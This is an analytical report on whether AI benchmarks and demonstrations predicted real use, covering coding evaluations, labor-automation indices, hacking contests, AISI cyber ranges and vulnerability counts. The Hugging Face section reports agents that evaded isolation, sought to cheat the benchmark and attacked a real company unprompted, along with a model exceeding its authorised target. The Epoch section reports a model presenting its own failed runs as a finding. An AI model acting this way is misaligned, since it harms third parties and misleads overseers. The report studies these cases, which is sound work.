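OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company stopped trusting SWE-bench Verified because its design was flawed and its material had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, and the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company then audited SWE-bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

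Broken tasks can raise or lower a score. The audit found that roughly a quarter of SWE-bench Pro's tasks had tests or instructions that could make a correct solution fail. The best models failed only about a fifth of all tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones, perhaps by guessing the unstated requirements or reproducing the original code from memory.

### Would maintainers accept the changes?

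In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR hired the maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, and the changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. For its main results, METR used the reviews only for changes that had passed the benchmark's tests and counted the rest as failures. It did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change, though they may sometimes have guessed.

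Maintainers can reject good code over a matter of taste. To measure how often this happens, METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68% to compare it with human programmers. A model whose changes they would merge for 34% of issues gets an adjusted score of 50%, meaning it does half as well as the humans. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human changes pass the tests.

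The models' test scores were on average 34.9 percentage points higher than their merge rates before the adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it. Together, these two figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and wrote a change the maintainers would merge for about 23%:

58 − 23 = 35 points before the adjustment,

58 − 23/0.68 ≈ 24 points after it.

METR's margin of error leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline, which comes from only 47 changes. The true baseline could plausibly be between 54% and 80%. Across that range, the adjusted gap would be about 16 to 29 points, which is clearly not zero.

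Some rejections concerned style or a project's conventions. In other cases the change broke code elsewhere or passed the tests without solving the problem. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than Anthropic's Claude models.

METR also estimated each model's *time horizon*, the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both numbers are rough because few of the benchmark's tasks are very short or very long, but anyone using the first one to plan work for the model would have greatly overestimated what it could do.

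METR concludes that the scores overstated how useful the models were without further help. It doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes, because each got only one attempt and couldn't respond to the reviewer's comments or revise its work, as human programmers usually do. Better prompting might also have resolved many of the complaints about quality. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. On the other hand, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models because real projects often require tests.

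The study gives only weak evidence about the trend. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference is smaller and no longer statistically significant among models that were the best available when they came out.

### Does AI make programmers faster?

The maintainers' verdicts help explain a surprising result from an earlier trial. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer.

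The best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, so METR and other experts expected them to save time. But when a change passes the tests and still isn't good enough, a developer has to read, understand and repair it, and an experienced developer may do the job faster alone. This is a plausible part of the reason the models didn't save time in the trial, though the trial doesn't prove it.

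METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time taken with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

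In METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%", the minus sign means that tasks took less time, though it is easy to misread as a slowdown. Both of the later intervals include the possibility of no effect, so on their own they don't establish that AI helped.

A bigger problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting any task that might take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

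Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks that take just as long with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand but 2 hours with AI. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the nine short tasks, the trial will show no saving.

METR had cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran an AI agent on one task while working on something else, which made it hard to record how long either took.

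METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much. The true time saving was likely larger than the estimates. The developers' reluctance to give up AI shows how widely it had spread and is some evidence that they found it useful, but it doesn't measure how much time they saved. METR's first trial had found that developers' own estimates of that could be quite unreliable.

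### The Remote Labor Index

A software change is usually one part of a larger job, and programming is only one kind of paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 complete projects, including product designs, architectural plans, animated videos, games and data analysis. Freelancers had already done most of these projects for clients. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

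An agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work and whether it meets the brief at least as well. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass, with no partial credit for nearly finished work.

The best agent on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed 2.1%, although it had passed the tests on about two-thirds of the issues in METR's study. Much of this difference comes from the kind of work, since the index includes a lot of design, sound and video. But some failures were basic. About 18% of submissions had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. One video was eight seconds long when the brief called for eight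 minutes. In another submission, a house's appearance changed from one picture to the next.

The agents did best on sound editing, simple images, reports and interactive charts. They often could not check their own work, especially when checking required playing a game or looking at a building from several sides.

Scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives an automation rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, less than a year after the benchmark's release. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, or about 99 of the 240 projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

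The rise came from better elicitation as well as better models. For Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety let each agent work for up to 24 hours with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent reviewed the result as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the reviewer accepted it or the money ran out. Nobody has reported how much of the rise came from these changes, but they are fair because a business using the models could make them too.

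A client also has to pay for failed attempts. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 a project. If every attempt had cost that much, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with the professionals' average of $633. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same spending per attempt would come to about $360 per accepted project. These are upper limits, since many attempts would cost less, and the easier projects may also be the cheaper ones. The people judging the first agents needed an average of only 11 minutes to check each project, so a client could reasonably try an agent first and hire a freelancer if it fails.

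A high automation rate wouldn't mean that AI could do all remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve talking with the client or working in a team. They also excluded jobs that take months to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking, and some programming work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser. Even on the projects they included, Fable 5.2 fails more often than it succeeds.

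### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave the best agents of early 2026 a set of Ho's regular work tasks. The agents failed all of them, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

A larger version followed in October. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each attempted 11 tasks, which included designing graphics, writing short research articles, building interactive data tools and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would have. It attempted each task once, without help.

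Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, with work that met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's. Even so, Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

One unmet requirement can spoil a piece of work, and some requirements are much harder to meet than others. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was able to plan and run a pilot experiment on other AI models, but it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, which would have made its report misleading even if it had done everything else correctly.

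The test also leaves out some of the models' successes. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a group removes tasks once AI can do them, the score on the remaining tasks will understate how much of the group's work AI has taken over.

### What the scores predicted

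Benchmark scores have been a fair guide to which models do better at paid work. The table compares four recent models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, with their automation rates on the Remote Labor Index. The Capabilities Index scores come from Mantell and Stewart (October 2026) and from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, November 2026). Anthropic published the automation rates.

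| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% |

The two measures rank the models in the same order, but the index would have been a poor guide to how much work Fable 5.2 could complete. Across the first three models, a three-point difference on the index goes with a difference of about three percentage points in the automation rate. Extending that pattern to Fable 5.2's index score of 174 would have given an automation rate of about 26%, but its actual rate was 41%. Four models, three of them from one company, are also too few to establish a general rule.

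A single index can hide differences that matter to a particular user. Lee's earlier breakdown of the scores, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167. A company choosing a model to write code would have done better to use the software engineering scores.

Epoch's next test on its own work produced a much larger discrepancy. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reported that Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's tasks (about 82% to 65%), although the two were roughly level at the top of the index. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre, meaning that Epoch might pay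 an outsider for the analysis but would expect better from its own staff.

Developers can't easily fix the problem by having AI judge the work in place of people. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human decisions on older models, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3%. On two newer models, it was far too generous, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human judges accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's when they accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models in almost the same order as people did.

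One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an automated judge can go wrong. The task was to redesign a bathroom and provide realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still bad at operating 3D software. The Center for AI Safety had little chance to discover this weakness in the judge with older models, because so few of their projects looked good enough to accept.

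Scores were even less useful for predicting when models would be ready for paid work. In early 2025, the best models solved about half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, but experienced developers took longer to finish their work when they used AI tools. That October, Mazeika and colleagues described AI systems as "far from capable" of handling the variety of remote work on their own. This was fair at the time, when the best agent completed one project in 40, but thirteen months later Fable 5.2 completed two in five. METR's maintainers reviewed no code from models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap they found dates from 2025 and may be much too large or too small for the models that programmers use now.

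## Hacking contests and attacks on real systems

An intruder who fails can often try again, so one successful break-in by an AI is stronger evidence of practical danger than one smooth ride was that self-driving taxis were practical. Defenders also need to find flaws, so hacking contests have raised hopes for better security as well as fears of attacks.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016

On 4 August 2016 DARPA, the agency behind the driverless races, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven computer systems played 96 rounds in just over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Without human help, each system had to find flaws in a set of programs, repair its own copies and prove that the flaws could be used in an attack. DARPA (2016) confirmed that Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won.

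The contest was much simpler than ordinary computing. Its programs could make only seven kinds of request to the operating system, whereas a normal system allows hundreds. Mayhem then entered the human contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention held in Las Vegas that week. The organisers adopted the simplified format so that Mayhem could play. It finished last, though at times it was ahead of some human teams.

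ForAllSecure's chief executive, David Brumley, said in PR Newswire's *CMU-spinoff ForAllSecure wins $2 million top prize* (2016) that the company wanted to "check the world's software for exploitable bugs" before attackers found them. ForAllSecure went on to sell Mayhem to businesses and the US military to test their own software. Mayhem was therefore deployed, but in a much smaller role than Brumley had described. The great surge in discovered flaws came ten years later, mostly because of language models, which Mayhem did not use.

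### The AI Cyber Challenge, 2025

DARPA's second contest used real open-source projects, and its competitors built their systems around language models (*SoK*, 2026). For the final, the organisers planted 70 flaws in software totalling 54 million lines of code. The seven finalists' systems had to find and repair these flaws without human help. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. The table combines figures from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* and CyberScoop.

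| Type of flaw | Found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Planted (70 in all) | 54 | 43 |
| Real, in Java programs | 12 | 11 |
| Real, in C programs | 6 | 0 |

These totals combine the work of all seven teams, so a buyer of any one system would have got less. The real flaws are the best evidence that the systems were useful, because finding them was in effect a blind test. The systems had found only one real flaw in the previous year's semifinal, which covered far fewer projects.

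The systems repaired none of the six real flaws in C, and bad luck is an unlikely explanation. They repaired roughly 80% as many planted flaws as they found. At that rate, the chance of failing on all six would be less than one in 10,000, if the cases were independent. Real flaws in C were evidently harder to fix than the planted ones, so the headline repair rate was a poor predictor of how well the systems would repair them.

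Computing for the whole final cost about $359,000, or roughly $152 per successful submission. The winners, Team Atlanta, wrote that a long contest in real time had demanded "extreme engineering reliability" as well as new ideas. This demand for reliability makes the contest closer to deployment than most demonstrations are.

Four of the systems were already free to download when DARPA announced the result, according to Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025). To encourage their use, DARPA and other agencies set aside $1.4 million for teams that could show they had deployed their systems in critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*.

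### From hidden flags to whole networks

Many tests of AI hacking ability borrow their format from capture-the-flag contests for humans. The organisers hide a piece of data, the flag, in a computer system, and a competitor who retrieves it has shown that the system can be broken into. The tasks are easy to score, but each usually tests only one skill. An attack on a company may require dozens of steps on many machines, and the attacker has to work out the steps.

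The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built simulated company networks to measure this longer work. The first, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from initial exploration to complete control, and the Institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026. It finished the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hidden-flag tasks.

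The two scores are closer than they look. If a model had to get all 32 steps right and its errors were independent, it would finish three attempts in ten with a success rate of about 96% per step (0.963^32 ≈ 0.3), and six in ten with 98.4%. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos did finish six in ten. Real attempts are easier than this calculation assumes because a model can retry a failed step.

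The Last Ones was an easy target in other respects. It had no defenders and few defensive tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The Institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but couldn't tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy, December 2026

The Institute spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. Earlier networks contained a deliberately weak route for models to find, but this one had none. The Institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

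The AI Security Institute (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy in every completed run. The table also includes times and costs from Constantin and run counts from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
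| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Much of the press coverage led with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The medians are also impressive, and they better reflect the model's usual performance. The Institute also reported that both Astra models had done original security research, which it had not seen in its networks before.

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this network (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). Zero Energy's network had the same weaknesses in all twelve runs, so the result is much better evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra could succeed there again than that it could succeed against twelve different companies.

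The conditions also favoured the models. The Institute switched off the safeguards that limit the models' help with hacking in public use. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no people watching for intruders and responding to them. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the Institute had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started as intruders who already had a foothold, so the runs did not test whether they could break in from outside.

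The models had no internet access, which worked against them. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less ground to cover. The Institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because more time or better elicitation might have revealed more ability.

GPT-6 Astra showed clearer limits in tests by Irregular, a security company that tries models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges Irregular rates as hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite", although GPT-6 Astra had beaten the Institute's hardest network every time.

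### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents had broken into a real company before the Zero Energy result. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one.

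METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Many had been given tasks that an error in the benchmark made impossible. They looked for ways to cheat, and on 11 July about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked, not to steal its answers.

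The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 full records of individual agents' work. This was far too much for them to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some of the activity was missing from their data, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. The exact counts may therefore be a little off, but the main events are well documented.

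No person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and many of them recognised that doing so was outside their task. In every contest and test described so far, the organisers told the systems to attack. Those tests were designed to measure whether a model could break into something, not whether it would do so without being told to.

OpenAI later built such a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol's failure rate suggests that such a test could have given warning in June. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood, and the next incident may be different.

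### Twice as many recorded flaws

When researchers make a software flaw public, it usually gets an entry, called a CVE, in a shared catalogue. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

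According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4% of these flaws, a share it describes as stable. Flaws found by AI don't seem to be more dangerous than others. Of the 1,061 that VulnCheck attributed to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%.

A stable share of twice as many flaws still means twice as many exploited flaws. Two other counts also show attacks rising, though more slowly. One is from Cisco's security unit, Talos, reported in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Martin Hinton, 2026), and the other is from Google, reported in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026).

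| Counted by | Recorded flaws | Flaws known to be exploited |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 100,222 by mid-November 2026 | About 1.4%, a stable share |
| Cisco Talos | Up 105% in a year | Additions to a US government list up 37% |
| Google | 5,045 in January 2026, 10,740 in August | 141 from January to August 2026, 127 in all of 2025 |

Google's figures average about 18 exploited flaws a month in 2026, up two-thirds from 11 a month in 2025. The true increase is uncertain because the three organisations define exploitation differently and attackers don't announce which flaws they use, but all three counts imply that it was substantial. Google's researchers attribute it mainly to attackers exploiting serious flaws faster, including ones that software makers had already fixed, and not to a large increase in previously unknown flaws.

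### The backlog of unfixed flaws

Finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to Mythos to find flaws in important software. By early November the project's public ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Since September, the ledger had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

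Those figures make the programme look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Microsoft's October release alone covered 1,415 flaws, one of which attackers had exploited, whereas its releases before June had averaged about 100 flaws a month. Many of the ledger's findings are also unconfirmed. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that by October it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to check only about 6,000 by hand.

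Still, the backlog is real, and there was an early sign of it in the AI Cyber Challenge, where systems were better at finding flaws than at repairing them. A year later, newer models had the same weakness. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every route to attack without changing how the program behaved. Some repairs passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, much like the code changes that METR's maintainers had rejected. Six difficult cases can't show how well models repair ordinary flaws, but they help explain why people still have to check the repairs.

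The contest could not have revealed the shortage of people because DARPA's scoring program judged each repair immediately. An open-source project may depend on a few volunteers, who also have to deal with reports that turn out to be wrong or unimportant. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe security flaws.

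### Did the scores forecast these events?

Test scores predicted the surge in discoveries fairly well. According to Anthropic, the best models' scores on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. The number of recorded flaws then doubled. The CyberGym task is very close to what security researchers use the models for, and those researchers could start using a new model the day it came out.

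The forecasts underestimated how quickly models would improve. The Institute estimates models' time horizons on hacking tasks, as METR did for coding, but at 80% reliability instead of 50%. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Newer models then beat that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The Institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected Zero Energy to "hold for a lot longer".

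The Hugging Face break-in also came sooner than a cautious reading of the tests would have suggested. Three months earlier, the best result on a simulated network had been three successes in ten attempts against an undefended target. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July experiment, failed every attempt at Zero Energy when the Institute tested it. That failure was a very poor guide to the limit of Sol's abilities, although the comparison is loose because the July agents included a different, unusually persistent model and Hugging Face may have been easier to enter than Zero Energy. Hundreds of agents also worked together for days, and a single agent's score doesn't measure what such a group can do.

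AI hacking in the real world advanced faster than the tests had suggested, even though some benchmark scores were probably too high. OpenAI worried that its models had seen old flaws during training, so it made a new version of the ExploitBench benchmark from flaws published between June and August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the original and 5.5% on the new version, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 39%. The newer flaws may be harder, but such large gaps suggest that familiarity with the old flaws had helped. A benchmark can therefore overstate how well a model handles new flaws, even when the next model or a large group of agents achieves more in practice, and sooner, than forecast.

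None of these benchmarks could have predicted how many of the new flaws attackers would exploit, because that depends on the attackers' goals, which programs their victims run and how quickly those victims install patches. The exploited share could still change, since Anthropic had made public only 7,349 of its 37,966 findings by November, and attackers had known about most of those for less than seven months. Talos expects the number of new flaws to level off once AI has searched the world's old code, which would give maintainers a chance to catch up.

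## Which features of a demonstration predicted success

The results of DARPA's 2025 contest were a fair guide to how well AI would find software flaws but overstated how well it would repair them. Many of the other cases were similarly mixed, so the table shows separately whether each system performed about as well in use as in its test and whether people adopted it. Before these two columns, it covers six questions about the test itself. Brackets show the later use where it differed from the test, and the last column describes the situation in December 2026.

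| Case | Same task as in use? | New cases from real use? | Scored the outcome itself? | Enough trials? | Included users and equipment? | Errors cheap to catch? | Did performance hold up? | Years to routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown translation, 1954 | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No | About 40, by another method |
| MYCIN, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Untested | Never |
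| Deep Blue, 1997 (business computing) | No | No | No | No | No | Unclear | Not comparable | None on record |
| Mammogram CAD, 1998 | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | 12 or fewer, without benefit |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 (robotaxis) | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Not at first | 13 |
| Watson, 2011 (cancer treatment) | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | 7 or fewer, then withdrawn |
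| AlphaGo, 2016 (video compression) | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Not comparable | 6, by a related program |
| Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | About 10 at scale, by another method |
| Google's eye screening, 2016 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | 2 to first clinics, 8 or fewer to wide use |
| Google's mammogram reader, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, in later tests | None after 6 |
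| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Under 1 |
| GPT-4's bar exam, 2023 (legal work) | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | About 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, early 2025 | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | About 1 |
| Google's hurricane model, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, for storm tracks | 1 or less |
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | About 1, mostly by other systems |

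Some of these answers are debatable. CAD's tests, for example, used real mammograms, but radiologists read them under test conditions.

### Performance and adoption

Testing on new cases from real use was the best predictor that performance would hold up in deployment. Of the five systems tested this way, four later performed about as well as their tests had suggested, and the fifth, MYCIN, was never deployed. Performance did not fully hold up after any of the eight other tests that had later results for comparison. Real cases bring complications that test designers did not think to include. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which used both planted and real flaws, systems repaired most of the planted flaws they found but none of the real ones in C.

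Testing the right task matters for much the same reason. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argued on its podcast that a high score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, shows that a model can answer questions like those, and that any wider conclusion is the listener's own. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski admitted that if he had been told in 2020 that AI would answer such questions, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy than had occurred by the time models got half of them right.

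Good performance did not ensure adoption, as MYCIN and Google's mammogram reader show. Most American radiologists did adopt CAD, but it brought patients no measurable benefit.

Adoption seems to depend on how much harm a mistake does and how much else people have to change to use the system. In the five cases where a system came into routine use within about two years, users could easily catch at least some errors. A lawyer can look up a citation and a programmer can run the code, but a passenger can do little about a robotaxi's mistake. Those five systems also required few other changes. Biologists can open AlphaFold's predictions in a web browser, while robotaxis needed fleets, maps and permits.

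Almost no test included the intended users and their equipment, so this column can't separate successes from failures. Leaving users out didn't matter for AlphaFold, but it hid the difficulties Thai nurses later had with Google's eye screening.

In two cases, useful work followed a victory that had given little reason to expect it. GPT-4's exam was a poor match for legal work, yet most law students working at firms were using AI two years later. They could use it without handing over the whole job. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. AlphaGo does badly on nearly every question in the table, but a method derived from AlphaGo's compresses YouTube videos.

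### Order, level and date

A test result can help forecast which of several systems will do better in use (*order*), how well a given system will do (*level*), or when people will use it regularly (*date*). Fifteen famous cases are too few to show how reliable each kind of forecast is. For order and level, researchers have compared far more programs.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built the new version of the ImageNet test on which well-known programs did worse. They collected photographs from the same website and roughly the same years as the originals, hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions, and kept 10,000. A program's accuracy on the new pictures followed its old accuracy closely:

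new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A program that scored 80% on the old test would score about 69% on the new one, and one that scored 70% would score about 57%. Scores fell by an amount that the field had taken about five years to gain, but the programs' ranking barely changed. AlexNet, which set off the boom in neural networks in 2012, ranked 64th on both tests.

Most of that fall came from the way the new pictures were chosen. Recht and colleagues had tried to make them as easy as the old ones by matching the share of workers who agreed with each label. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that with about ten workers per picture, this share is partly luck. The new pictures came from a pool containing many unclear ones, so a new picture with a high share was more likely to be an unclear one whose label had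 won agreement by chance. When 40 workers looked at each picture, they agreed with 85.2% of the old labels on average and 80.7% of the new ones. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point fall remained unexplained. The programs were less fragile than the first result suggested, but their scores still depended heavily on small choices by the people who built the test.

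The ranking of models also holds under some larger changes. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar data. Models that did better on familiar satellite images also did better on images from later years, and the relation was almost perfectly regular. It was looser for wildlife photographs taken by cameras in new places.

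For slides of tissue from breast cancer patients, accuracy at familiar hospitals did not predict accuracy at a new one. Models that were right 95% of the time on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new one. The new hospital could have picked a useless model, because the good and bad ones had identical scores on familiar slides. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that models with better scores on familiar data can even do worse elsewhere when the training data contain errors and many irrelevant features.

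Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested whether programs that did better on ImageNet were also better starting points for other tasks, whereas Miller and colleagues mostly kept the task the same and changed the pictures. They retrained 19 programs, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on each of six practical tasks, such as spotting diseased cassava leaves or grading diabetic eye disease. On four of the six, gains in ImageNet accuracy after the early years brought little or no improvement. Among programs above 70% on ImageNet, ten extra points of accuracy came with only about a tenth of a point more on the eye photographs, which were scored on a 100-point measure of agreement with clinicians.

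The eye programs could still improve, since varying the colours and geometry of the training pictures added about three points to their scores. ImageNet scores predicted progress somewhat better on animal photographs and on microscope images of proteins. An earlier study had found that ImageNet scores predicted results well on 12 other collections, but the pictures in those collections all came from the web, like ImageNet's.

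Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about rankings much better than claims about error rates. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that the rankings are reliable only for pictures that resemble ImageNet's. Even for those pictures, the rankings are least reliable among the best programs, which are the ones buyers usually choose between. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared the original scores with scores on more careful labels, and the two agreed less closely towards the top. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks for language models, which found that the leading models' scores had bunched closely together on 29 of them.

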